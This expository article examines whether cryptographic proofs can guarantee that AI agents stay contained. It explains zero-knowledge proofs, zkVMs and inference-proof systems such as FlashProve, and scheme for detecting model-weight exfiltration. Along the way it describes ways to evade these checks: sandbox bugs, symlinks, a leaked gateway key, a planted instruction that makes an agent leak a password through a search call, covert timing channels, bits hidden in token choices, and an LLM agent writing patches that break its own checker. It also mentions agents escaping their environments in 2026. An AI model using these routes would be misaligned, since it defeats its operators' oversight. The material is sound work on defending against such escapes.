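# Can cryptographic proofs guarantee that an AI agent stays contained?

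## What containment means and what a cryptographic proof shows

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening files, calling other programs or sending requests over a network, and the surrounding software carries them out. Containment means keeping the agent inside a permitted environment, so that it affects only what its operator allows. Operators mostly rely on sandboxes, access rules and monitoring, and they test whether these work. Cryptographic proofs seem to offer firmer assurance, because they let one party convince another that a computation went as claimed, even if the second party has no reason to trust the first. Several agents got out of their permitted environments in 2026, which has made it urgent to know whether such proofs could certify that an agent stays contained.

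### The confinement problem

Lampson described the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a service program that somebody else wrote. Even if the operating system stops the program from touching anything it has no right to touch, the program can still harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Bad work leaves the customer with a wrong output as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the prevention of leaks the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that holds for any program. A confined program may fail to work, or get caught trying to escape, but it must be unable to leak.

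His examples begin with obvious routes, such as a file that the service writes into its owner's directory, and move on to less obvious ones. The service can encode a few bits in the bill it sends. If the operating system prevents one program from writing a file while another reads it, the service can open and close files in a pattern that an accomplice detects by trying to open the same files. The service can also alternate between heavy computation and heavy disk use while the accomplice watches how fast the machine runs. This last signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the service has any effect on the machine's speed.

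Lampson used "covert channel" only for routes like the last one, which nobody intended to carry information. Later writers use the term more broadly. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, from the documentation of an early time-sharing system, includes the case where one process fills a shared table and another notices that it is full. For AI agents, it is useful to define a covert channel broadly, as any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing.

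Total isolation would block all of these leaks, but the confined program could keep no memory between uses and never call another program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even reading from a disk involves a call to the operating system. His weaker rule lets the program call others as long as each is either confined too or trusted. The operating system then has to be trusted and has to block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the channels that remain, the customer should fix in advance what goes into them, and the operating system should enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

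An AI agent can delete a database or spend money as well as leak information. A *containment guarantee* is therefore a justified claim that an agent can cause no effect outside a stated set, whatever it tries. No finite amount of testing can establish that last, demanding condition. Every such guarantee also depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must work as assumed for the guarantee to hold. In Lampson's setting, the trusted base is mainly the operating system.

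### An example agent

The later arguments use the example of an agent that may read files under one folder, `/workspace`. It may call two tools: `search_docs`, which looks up a phrase in a documentation index, and `send_report`, which delivers text to the agent's user. It may take at most 20 steps, where a step is one file read or one tool call.

Even this agent has most of Lampson's channels. The report is a legitimate channel, but the agent could word it to carry information the user doesn't notice. Whoever runs the search index receives the agent's search phrases. The pauses between steps are a covert channel to anyone who can observe the timing. A containment guarantee for this agent has to either close these channels or list them among the permitted effects.

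### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing about hidden data except that a given statement about it is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the idea. It replaced the written proof with a conversation between a prover, who may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, who has limited computing power but can flip coins and ask questions.

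One of their examples shows how this works. A number x is a square modulo a whole number m if some y exists for which y² and x leave the same remainder on division by m. The prover claims that x is *not* a square. The verifier picks a random r that shares no factor with m, then secretly flips a coin to decide whether to send r² or x·r² (modulo m). If x is not a square, then x·r² is not a square either, so a sufficiently powerful prover can tell which one was sent and name the result of the flip. If x is a square, both messages are random squares, and the prover can only guess. After n coin flips, the prover gets away with a false claim with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in 10³⁰ for n = 100.

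The example has the first two properties that every such system needs. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever strategy the prover follows. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, but it does have to trust that the coins are random.

*Zero knowledge*, the third property, means that the verifier could have written the conversation alone. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the verifier to a reporter deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can already type out the same conversation at home, the call will add nothing. In the squares example, an honest verifier could write the conversation alone because the prover only names the results of the verifier's own coin flips. A dishonest verifier could send some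 other number and learn whether it is a square. The 1985 paper has a more elaborate protocol that prevents this.

Modern systems put the claim into a general form. There is a public statement x, a hidden witness w, and a relation R, which is a fixed rule for deciding which pairs (x, w) fit together. The prover's claim is always:

> I know w such that R(x, w) holds.

*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives the example of a password. Alice has published a hash of her password, a scrambled value that anyone can compute from the password but nobody can feasibly reverse. Here x is the hash, w is the password, and R(x, w) holds if hashing w gives x. Alice can later prove, without revealing the password, that she published x. To do this she must prove that she knows w, because some string with the right hash may well exist whether or not she knows it.

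R can be any relation that a computer can check efficiently. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every statement with an efficiently checkable witness has a zero-knowledge proof. Checking an agent's log against a written policy is easily efficient enough to qualify.

### From a relation to the run of a program

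To apply this to a log, the prover first commits to one particular log. A *commitment* is a short value that fixes hidden data, such as a log or a model's weights, so that nobody can change the data later without being noticed. A simple commitment is a hash of the data together with a random string. The random string keeps others from guessing the data, and the hash function makes it infeasible to find different data with the same commitment.

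Next, the relation needs a suitable format. Most proof systems work on an *arithmetic circuit*, a network of gates each of which adds or multiplies two numbers modulo a large prime p. Every condition in R has to come down to such sums and products. Take the limit of 20 steps, and let n be the number of steps in the log. The prover adds five values b₀ to b₄ to the witness. The circuit checks that bᵢ² − bᵢ = 0 for each of them, which forces each to be 0 or 1, and it checks that

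20 − n = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄.

Such values exist if n is 20 or less, but if n is 21, the left side is −1. Modulo p, that is the very large number p − 1, and no choice of five bits adds up to it. A similar check keeps n from wrapping round. Thaler describes such bit-by-bit comparisons as a standard building block.

Questioning a prover about every log would be impractical, so the proof also has to work without interaction. A *zkSNARK* is a zero-knowledge "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", a short proof that consists of a single message. Designers usually remove the interaction by replacing the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function applied to the prover's messages so far, which the prover cannot steer. The word "argument" indicates a slightly weaker guarantee than in 1985, because soundness now holds only against provers who cannot break the underlying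 cryptography.

Writing circuits by hand is slow and error-prone. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, avoids this work by using one circuit that encodes a whole simple processor, so it can prove the run of any program compiled for that processor. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes the usual workflow. A developer writes the program, called the guest, in an ordinary language and compiles it. A second program, the host, prepares the guest's inputs. The zkVM runs the guest and records every instruction and memory access, the guest commits its public outputs, and the prover turns the recording into a proof. The verifier checks this proof against the public inputs, the outputs and an identifier of the compiled program, without running the program again. The recording is valid if each step follows from the previous one by the processor's rules and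 each memory read returns the value last written there.

A zkVM can have bugs even when the mathematics behind it is sound. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them, which could make a zkVM accept an invalid run or reject a valid one. Tan and colleagues studied compiler bugs, which matter because a zkVM proof is bound to the compiled program and not to the source code that people review. Of 88 known compiler bugs, 48 made a guest program commit a wrong output on SP1, a popular zkVM. Existing guest programs rarely triggered these bugs by accident, but an LLM agent asked to write innocent-looking patches that would trigger them succeeded in 11 of 20 projects. It found twelve working combinations of project and bug. Four led to a wrong output and eight to a failure on a valid input. The compiler therefore belongs in the trusted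 base, and it seems unwise to let a contained agent contribute code to its own checker.

### What the relation covers

Suppose the operator of the example agent wants to prove that the agent followed its policy. The public statement x contains the policy and a commitment to the log. The witness w is the log and the random string that opens the commitment. R(x, w) holds if the log matches the commitment, has at most 20 entries, lists no tool except `search_docs` and `send_report`, and contains only file paths that begin with `/workspace/`. The operator publishes a proof, and it verifies.

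The agent may have exploited a bug in its sandbox and opened a network connection that the logging software never saw. `/workspace/notes.txt` may have been a link to a password file elsewhere on the disk, with only the harmless name recorded in the log. The operator may have made the log up. In all of these cases R(x, w) is true and the proof is valid, with no break in the cryptography. R checks only the data in x and w, so it reflects the rest of the world only as far as someone has recorded it there correctly. This gap between a proof about committed data and the truth of that data is called the *source-integrity gap*. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges an assumption of this kind for its own proofs, and notes that the alternative, a log signed by a trusted recorder, needs an assumption about the recorder instead.

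Running the agent's whole software inside a zkVM would not prove that the agent is contained. A zkVM guest has no operating system and cannot open a file, so the host supplies the file's contents as an input. The proof covers what the guest did with that input, but not where the host got the file or what else the host's machine was doing at the time. Zero knowledge does not help either, because it protects an honest prover's secrets from a curious verifier but does not stop a prover from leaking them. It also hides the log, so a human reader cannot notice anything odd in it.

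### Three claims

Much of the confusion about proofs and containment comes from running together three different claims:

1. This computation ran correctly.
2. These recorded actions were permitted.
3. No other effect was possible.

A zkVM proof supports the claim that a computation was done correctly. So does an *inference proof*, which shows that a committed model produced a certain output from a certain input. Both are real progress on Lampson's problem of programs that do their work incorrectly, for which he saw no general technical remedy in 1973 short of certifying the program. Neither addresses his other problem, that a program may leak data.

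The operator's proof in the last example established the claim about recorded actions. This type of proof, a *compliance proof*, shows that a recorded or requested action satisfies a written policy.

Only the claim that no other effect was possible is a containment guarantee. It requires that every effect lie in the permitted set, for every strategy the agent might follow. Correctness and compliance proofs have a different logical form, since they show that there exists a witness w that fits the statement x. A log describes one run, so even a complete and accurate log cannot establish that all possible runs stay within the permitted set.

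Some proofs do cover all strategies. *Formal verification* produces machine-checked proofs that a program meets a specification for every possible input, and one could even use such a proof as the witness w and show in zero knowledge that it exists. But the proof is about a model of the software, and someone still has to justify the step from the model to the machine. For this step, *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes *effect exclusivity*, which means that every external effect of the agent passes through the checked interface. Its guarantee does not cover bugs in the operating system or the hardware. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) starts from signed logs and needs much the same assumption, which it calls trace completeness. It lists this as an assumption about the deployment, not the cryptography, and supports it by giving a single component all the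 credentials that allow changes to the outside world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) is more permissive and lets an agent keep direct access to a service, but only if the model covers all effects possible through that access.

A valid proof is good evidence that an agent is contained only if there are good reasons to believe that premise. Those reasons have to come from how the machine, its operating system and its network connections are built.

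### Evidence and enforcement

A proof that the operator produces after the run is evidence. It can show a customer or regulator that the recorded actions were within the rules, and a missing or failed proof can trigger an investigation. The effect of evidence depends on what people can do with it, as with Lampson's dissatisfied customer, who can use the wrong output to claim compensation. It does not bring back data that has already left, and it is far from clear that the prospect of an audit would deter an AI agent as it deters a company.

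Enforcement means checking an action before it happens and allowing it only if the check succeeds. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) propose such a design in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*. The agent commits to a request and proves that the request satisfies the policy. A gateway verifies the proof, checks that it is recent and unused, and answers "permit" or "deny". The proof can help prevent harm here, but the gateway is what blocks the action, so it must be able to refuse requests.

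Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández state that a valid proof does not imply that the system executes the request the gateway approved, because the circuit works on a committed description of the request and has no access to what happens at run time. They suggest closing this gap with another trusted mechanism, such as hardware that certifies the software it runs.

The agent could defeat the gateway more simply by sending the report another way. Suppose that `send_report` in the example needs a secret key, and the operator gives the key only to the gateway. The agent then cannot send anything without a valid proof. But if a developer has left a copy of the key in a file under `/workspace`, the policy allows the agent to read it. If the agent also finds a way onto the network, it can contact the reporting service directly, even though every proof the gateway checked is still valid.

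## FlashProve: proving which model produced an answer

A user who sends a prompt to a hosted language model cannot tell which model wrote the reply. The provider may have switched to a cheaper model, or an intruder on the server may have altered the text. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published FlashProve, a research prototype that uses inference proofs to tie each reply to a committed model and a prompt. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and the code is public. FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters, so it gives a fair idea of what inference proofs can now do and how much they could add to containment.

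### Committing to the weights

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and the provider starts by committing to them. A plain hash would fix the weights, but a verifier would need all of them to check anything, so FlashProve combines hashing with an error-correcting code. Solberg (2026), who presents a competing system in *Sable*, identifies the components as Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees.

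A Reed–Solomon code treats the data as points on a polynomial and adds more points from the same polynomial. With two numbers the polynomial is a straight line, so 3 and 5 become 3, 5, 7, 9. Different data give a different line, and two lines meet in at most one point, so changing the data means changing at least three of the four values. A verifier that checks only a few random positions therefore has a good chance of noticing. A Merkle tree lets the prover reveal those positions one at a time. The prover hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. To reveal a position, the prover gives the value and the few other hashes the verifier needs to recompute the final hash.

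Each proof reveals some positions of the encoded weights. Random numbers mixed into the encoding keep these positions from exposing the weights, but only until a certain number have been revealed. Solberg puts FlashProve's limit at 688,127 batches of requests, or about 16.5 million requests at the benchmark's 24 per batch. After that, the provider has to commit to the weights again.

### Replacing floating-point arithmetic

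Language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. The result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and on a graphics processor this order varies with the software and the number of requests in progress. A tiny difference can change the next token, which then changes the rest of the reply.

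A proof needs a single right answer, so FlashProve proves an integer version of the model in which every rounding step is defined exactly. FlashProve's proof system works with these integers modulo the prime p = 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. For example, if A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, then the product AB is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the prover claims instead that the product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

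The verifier could redo the multiplication, but it is cheaper to pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr modulo p. With r = (2, 3):

- Br = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38)
- A(Br) = (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236)
- Cr = (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 51·3) = (104, 239)

The second entries disagree, so C is wrong. They always differ by the second entry of r, so the verifier misses the error only if that entry is 0, which has probability 1/p. For any wrong C, the probability of missing the error is at most 1/p. If a row of C is off by (e₁, e₂), the error goes unnoticed only if e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ = 0 modulo p, and exactly one in p vectors satisfies this. For matrices with n rows and columns, the check takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing the product the usual way. With n = 5,000, that is 75 million instead of 125 billion.

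### From one product to a whole model

The verifier of an inference proof has neither A nor B. B holds the hidden weights, and A holds intermediate results that nobody sent. Sable handles this with the *sumcheck protocol*, which reduces a claim about a whole product to a claim about one value of each matrix. It first turns the matrices into polynomials:

A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y  
B(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z

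When the variables are 0 or 1, they pick out a row and a column. A(1, 0) = 3, for example, is the entry in the second row and first column. The product is the sum A(x, 0)·B(0, z) + A(x, 1)·B(1, z), which works out to 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz. These polynomials also have values at all other numbers modulo p, and the protocol uses those to catch errors:

1. The verifier picks a random point, say x = 2 and z = 3. The true product has the value 100 there. The prover's false version, with 51 in place of 50, has 5xz as its last term and gives 106.
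2. The prover sends the polynomial g(y) = A(2, y)·B(y, 3), and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the value from the previous step. The true g is (5 + y)(8 + 2y), for which the sum is 40 + 60 = 100. A cheating prover has to send a different quadratic polynomial, whose two values add up to 106.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and checks that g(4) equals A(2, 4)·B(4, 3) = 9·16 = 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree in at most two points, so a false one passes with probability at most 2/p.

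The verifier still needs only A(2, 4) and B(4, 3). The prover opens B(4, 3) from the commitment to the weights. A is the output of the model's previous layer, so A(2, 4) = 9 becomes a claim about that layer, and the protocol continues back through the layers to the prompt, which the verifier knows. Each doubling of the matrix size adds only one round. FlashProve belongs to a broader family, interactive oracle proofs, in which the verifier reads a few random positions of the prover's messages. It relies on the same fact, that two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point.

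Some steps of a model require more than addition and multiplication. The softmax function, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. Both FlashProve and Sable replace such functions with tables that list an output for every input, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table. In Sable's method, each pair becomes a number a, each table row becomes a number t, and the prover states how many times, m, it used that row. The verifier then picks a random Z and checks that the sum of 1/(Z − a) over all the pairs equals the sum of m/(Z − t) over the table. If a pair is missing from the table, its term has no match in the other sum, so the two sums almost never agree.

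This method can fail to detect a false pair that is repeated p times, because the copies add up to 0 modulo p. Sable's prime p is only about 2 billion, and a run on 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits the lookups into groups smaller than p.

### Removing the conversation

The check only works if the prover cannot predict the random choices. A prover who knew that r would be (2, 3) could falsely claim that the second row of the product is (46, 48), and the check would pass because 46·2 + 48·3 = 236.

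Designers therefore derive r from a hash of the prover's messages, a step called the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*. If the prover changes C, r changes too. The prover can still try one false C after another until one produces an r that lets it pass. With a one in 2³¹ chance per try, this would not take long. Sable avoids this by drawing its random values from larger number systems, with about 2¹²⁴ or 2²⁴⁸ elements.

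The client finally checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. This takes neither the weights nor a graphics processor.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. The model is a *mixture of experts*, which means it uses only part of its network for each token, about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters. On one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second. Help Net Security reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and a client must download a 6.5 MB commitment once.

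The proofs take a lot of computation. Anthropic compared the prover with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on the same model. Per graphics processor, proving took about 72 times as long as running the model in vLLM overall, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load.

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, most of which can be prompt. By default, the proof checks only one new token at the end of the window. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed. The figure also depends on handling 24 windows at once. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), a paper proposing a way to check a server's matrix products with less computation, cites 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt.

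The limit of 1,024 tokens is well under a thousand words of English. The example agent would probably exceed it within a few steps, since its prompt holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and the contents of the files it has read. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further limits from Anthropic's technical report. The prototype needs a mixture-of-experts model, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. Proof generation time might also leak information about the weights, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. Anthropic left this risk out of scope.

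FlashProve also assumes deterministic decoding, meaning the model always picks the token with the highest score. Most services pick at random among the likely tokens. Even if a service always picked the top token, floating-point arithmetic could make its choices differ from the integer model's. Solberg cites Anthropic's finding that the top token of the integer model differs from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times if mismatches were independent. Consistent with this, Ticong reports that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer model at every position.

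A provider can respond by serving the integer model to its customers and accepting any loss of quality and speed, or by using FlashProve's optional check, which accepts some tokens other than the top one. The optional check weakens the guarantee because whoever controls the server can choose among the accepted tokens. If the check accepted two tokens at each of 500 positions, a reply could carry 500 hidden bits and still pass.

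In *FlashProve-Next*, which is independent of FlashProve despite its name, Song (2026) objects that the integer model "is not what runs" on real services. Song would leave the floating-point computation unchanged and check random samples of it, with a tolerance for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every reply without failing the check. Song chose these settings to catch wholesale cheating, such as swapping in a cheaper model. Stricter settings need more samples.

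### How far the field has come

Until recently, inference proofs were practical only for small models. In their 2025 paper *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues wrote that existing systems either could not handle language models or were too inefficient. Their own system proves a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds. The table gives reported results for several systems.

| System | Model | Reported proving time or speed |
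|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | about 22 seconds per run, on an ordinary processor |
| zkLLM | up to 13 billion parameters | under 15 minutes per run |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable | a different model | 53 to 77 tokens per second |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 110 tokens per second |

FlashProve and VerInf are the closest comparison because both used the same model. FlashProve was more than 5,000 times faster, although the VerInf figure is from Anthropic's report and the hardware may have differed. The company Attestable announced its system in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system accepts up to 16,000 tokens and labels its results "alpha". Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders cannot confirm the system's speed.

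Sable proves more about a reply than FlashProve does: every token, the stopping rule, and random sampling from a seed fixed in advance. With FlashProve, a server could cut a reply short and the proof would still verify. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits open models and auditors. A proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, but this does not mean Sable is faster than FlashProve, because their slowdowns are measured against different baselines.

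Other designs make different compromises. DeepProve covers all the tokens a model generates from a prompt. NANOZK splits a model into layers and proves them separately. ZK-DeepSeek, described in Wang's *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), combines many proofs into one by proving that each smaller proof verifies, which keeps the final proof the same size however large the model is. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses a modified version of DeepProve's code and gets as far as Llama-2-70B, in a single run, by proving only a random sample of layers. Sampling saves a lot of work but lets more errors through. If a proof covers 8 of 80 layers, a prover who falsifies one layer goes undetected nine times out of ten.

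An auditor who has the weights can recompute some of the replies, which takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof. These proofs are most useful when the provider will not share the weights.

### How a sound protocol fails in code

All of these guarantees assume that the code implements the mathematics correctly. A single missing check can break them, as rounding shows. To prove that 50/8 rounds to 6, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder u such that 50 + 4 = 8q + u, and the circuit checks that u is between 0 and 7. The correct values are q = 6 and u = 6. But if the circuit works modulo 101, q = 19 and u = 3 also satisfy the equation, because 8·19 + 3 = 155 = 54 + 101. A circuit that doesn't limit q would accept 19 as the rounded value of 50/8. Limiting q to at most 11 prevents this, since 8q + u then stays below 101.

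A real model has many such limits, and each has to be right. Solberg tested Sable with forged proofs, including two that would have succeeded if certain limits had been slightly looser. Tests like these are useful, but they only cover the forgeries someone thought of.

Mistakes can also occur in the Fiat–Shamir step. If the code in the matrix example left C out of the hash, a prover could compute r first and then choose the false row (46, 48) to fit. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that the step can fail even without a coding mistake. The paper attacks a proof system based on a standard protocol that is sound when a live verifier asks the questions. The attack uses a program written to compute the Fiat–Shamir hash as it runs, so the program can anticipate the supposedly random questions and the prover can get a false output accepted. Replacing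 the hash function does not help as long as the system can prove programs complex enough to compute the new one. The attack seems less worrying if everyone has agreed on a harmless program beforehand. In inference proofs, the architecture is public but the provider chooses the weights, so the program is only partly agreed in advance.

Formal verification can rule out many of these errors, but only in the parts it covers. Succinct Labs, which develops the SP1 zkVM, announced in October 2025 that the core processor circuits of a new version, SP1 Hypercube, would be formally verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that this work established strong security properties for parts of the system, but the system as a whole still had a bug. *ArkLib*, which introduces a Lean library of verified proof systems,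 describes the security proofs as long, probabilistic and intricate, which is a reason to expect such problems.

Anthropic also used Lean to prove the soundness, completeness and zero knowledge of FlashProve's protocol. It published a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++ for everyday use. The Lean verifier comes with a proof that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, but the C++ verifier has no such proof. The two agreed on every test, but a skilled attacker would look for a proof that only the C++ verifier accepts, so running both would be prudent for an important reply.

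Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three versions of the system that may not match. Someone also has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express what users care about. The prover has no formal guarantee. This matters less for soundness, because a correct verifier rejects false claims whatever software produced them, but a faulty prover could leak the weights.

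### A valid proof of a harmful command

Even if its code had no bugs, FlashProve would not contain an agent. Suppose a file in the example agent's `/workspace` folder contains a password and an instruction, planted by an attacker, to put all passwords into a search phrase. The model reads the file and writes a call to `search_docs` with the password in it. Whoever runs the search index now has the password. The provider produces an inference proof for this step, and the proof verifies because the committed model did produce this output from this prompt. The relation checks only that the output follows from the weights and prompt, not whether it is harmful. Adding a rule about permitted outputs to the relation would make it a compliance proof, with the difficulties that the policy itself brings.

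An inference proof also doesn't cover what happens before and after the model runs. The software around the model assembles the prompt and may insert a false search result. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what *FlashProve-Next* guarantees. After the run, the same software turns the model's text into actions. If a bug makes it treat part of a search phrase as a system command, the proof that the model produced the phrase is still valid.

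The proofs also don't reveal runs for which no proof is produced. As Song points out for *FlashProve-Next*, a proof shows that the provider holds a suitable record of a computation, but not which processor did what. The same server could run the model a thousand more times for other purposes without producing any proofs. If an agent copied its weights to another machine, nobody would receive a faulty proof that might alert them to the copy.

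Making the agent wait for a proof before each action would not help much. At about 80 seconds to prove and verify a single token, 20 steps of one token each would take nearly 27 minutes, and longer commands would probably take more. The requirement would stop an intruder who had replaced the model or altered its output, but the harmful search would still go ahead after the wait, because the model itself produced it and its proof is valid.

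### What the proof contributes

Protection against a replaced model is still useful, because the tests that developers and outside evaluators run before release reveal little about a service that secretly runs a different model. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out proofs of which model version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. They would let an auditor check that the deployed model is the one that third parties evaluated, and would help developers detect tampering by insiders. Anthropic has suggested that a developer could prove that it used a particular model for a safety analysis, and that a regulator could require companies to serve only approved models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such proofs could also help verify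 compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on the speed of AI development.

Inference proofs help with containment by leaving fewer things to take on trust. An operator might argue that an agent is safe partly because its model refused dangerous requests in tests. That argument assumes the same model is now running, and an inference proof can replace the provider's word that it is. The proof cannot show that the model will refuse requests that nobody tested.

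The proof covers the integer version of the model, so evaluators would also have to test that version, and the provider would have to serve it. If evaluators tested the floating-point version instead, the proof would connect the service to a model they had not tested. Given how often the two versions choose different tokens, it would be unwise to assume that they behave alike when an attacker is looking for weaknesses. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and it describes the published code as an unmaintained research artifact.

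## Checking everything that leaves a server or a data centre

An inference proof shows which model produced a reply, but someone who controls the server can still send data out by another route. If the operator closes all the other routes, data can leave only inside the replies, and checking that each reply is the one the model should have produced leaves little room for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the theft of a model's weights. Its scheme recomputes replies and needs no zero-knowledge proofs, but it shows how verified inference can support a containment claim.

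### The theft as a game

In their scenario, an attacker controls the inference server, the machine that runs the model, and has an accomplice outside. The provider cannot simply block outgoing traffic, because customers expect replies, often hundreds of gigabytes of them a day. Simple filters would notice long strings of numbers, so the attacker hides the weights in ordinary-looking text. Rinberg and colleagues turn this into a game:

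1. The attacker and the accomplice agree on a method in advance.
2. The game draws n random bits, which stand for the weights, and a random seed for the model to use.
3. The attacker sees the bits and the seed and writes a reply.
4. A checker, the "warden", examines the reply and the seed. If it flags the reply, the attacker loses.
5. The accomplice reads the reply and tries to name all n bits.

A warden is secure if it rarely flags honest replies and no attacker does noticeably better than guessing. The main bound comes from counting the replies the warden accepts. If it accepts only M different replies for a given prompt and seed, the accomplice can arrive at no more than M different answers, so an attacker hiding n bits wins with probability at most M/2ⁿ. With n = 20 and M = 1,024, that is one in 1,024. The bound holds for every method of hiding the bits, as a containment guarantee requires.

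### A single exit

The game allows only one way out, so the operator has to build the real system with only one. In the proposed design, everything that enters or leaves the inference server passes through an API server. The API server releases a reply only if there is a matching request, and it records the prompt, reply and seed in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the logged replies.

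The trusted base includes the API server, the log and the verification server. The attacker must not be able to predict which replies will be checked, or the weights could leave in the others. The seed must also come from a trusted source, because an attacker who chose it could use the choice to send information. The paper's threat model lets outside users set seeds, but an appendix rules this out.

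The paper also assumes there are no side channels such as timing, which leaves out the part of the problem that Lampson thought hardest. It recommends sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths, but does not prove that these measures are enough.

Checking takes fairly little compute. A model generates a reply one token at a time, but a checker that already has the whole reply can process all positions at once, which typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. The checker also doesn't need to see every reply. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

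### Allowing for honest randomness

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, point out that the random choice of tokens gives a dishonest provider an excuse, since it can claim to have drawn any token with a non-zero probability. A recorded seed removes the excuse. In one common method, the server adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from the seed, so the checker can reproduce them:

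| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| a | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| his | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The server should send "a". Floating-point arithmetic may change the totals slightly from one run to the next, but it is unlikely to change them enough to make "his" the winner. But if the two highest totals were 2.600 and 2.599, an honest server could send either token, so the checker would have to accept both. A choice between two accepted tokens can carry one bit of information, and a choice among eight can carry three bits.

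Such near-ties are uncommon. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and compared replies that had begun identically. At about 95% of the points they examined, all these replies continued with the same token. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware, the figure was 99.8%.

The checker therefore estimates the probability that rounding noise produced the token the server sent. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, uses a statistical test to determine whether such noise explains all the differences or the provider departed from the agreed model or settings. Rinberg and colleagues class a token as safe if noise could plausibly explain it. They class an implausible token as suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices, and as dangerous otherwise. They then add up the most information that each kind of token could carry.

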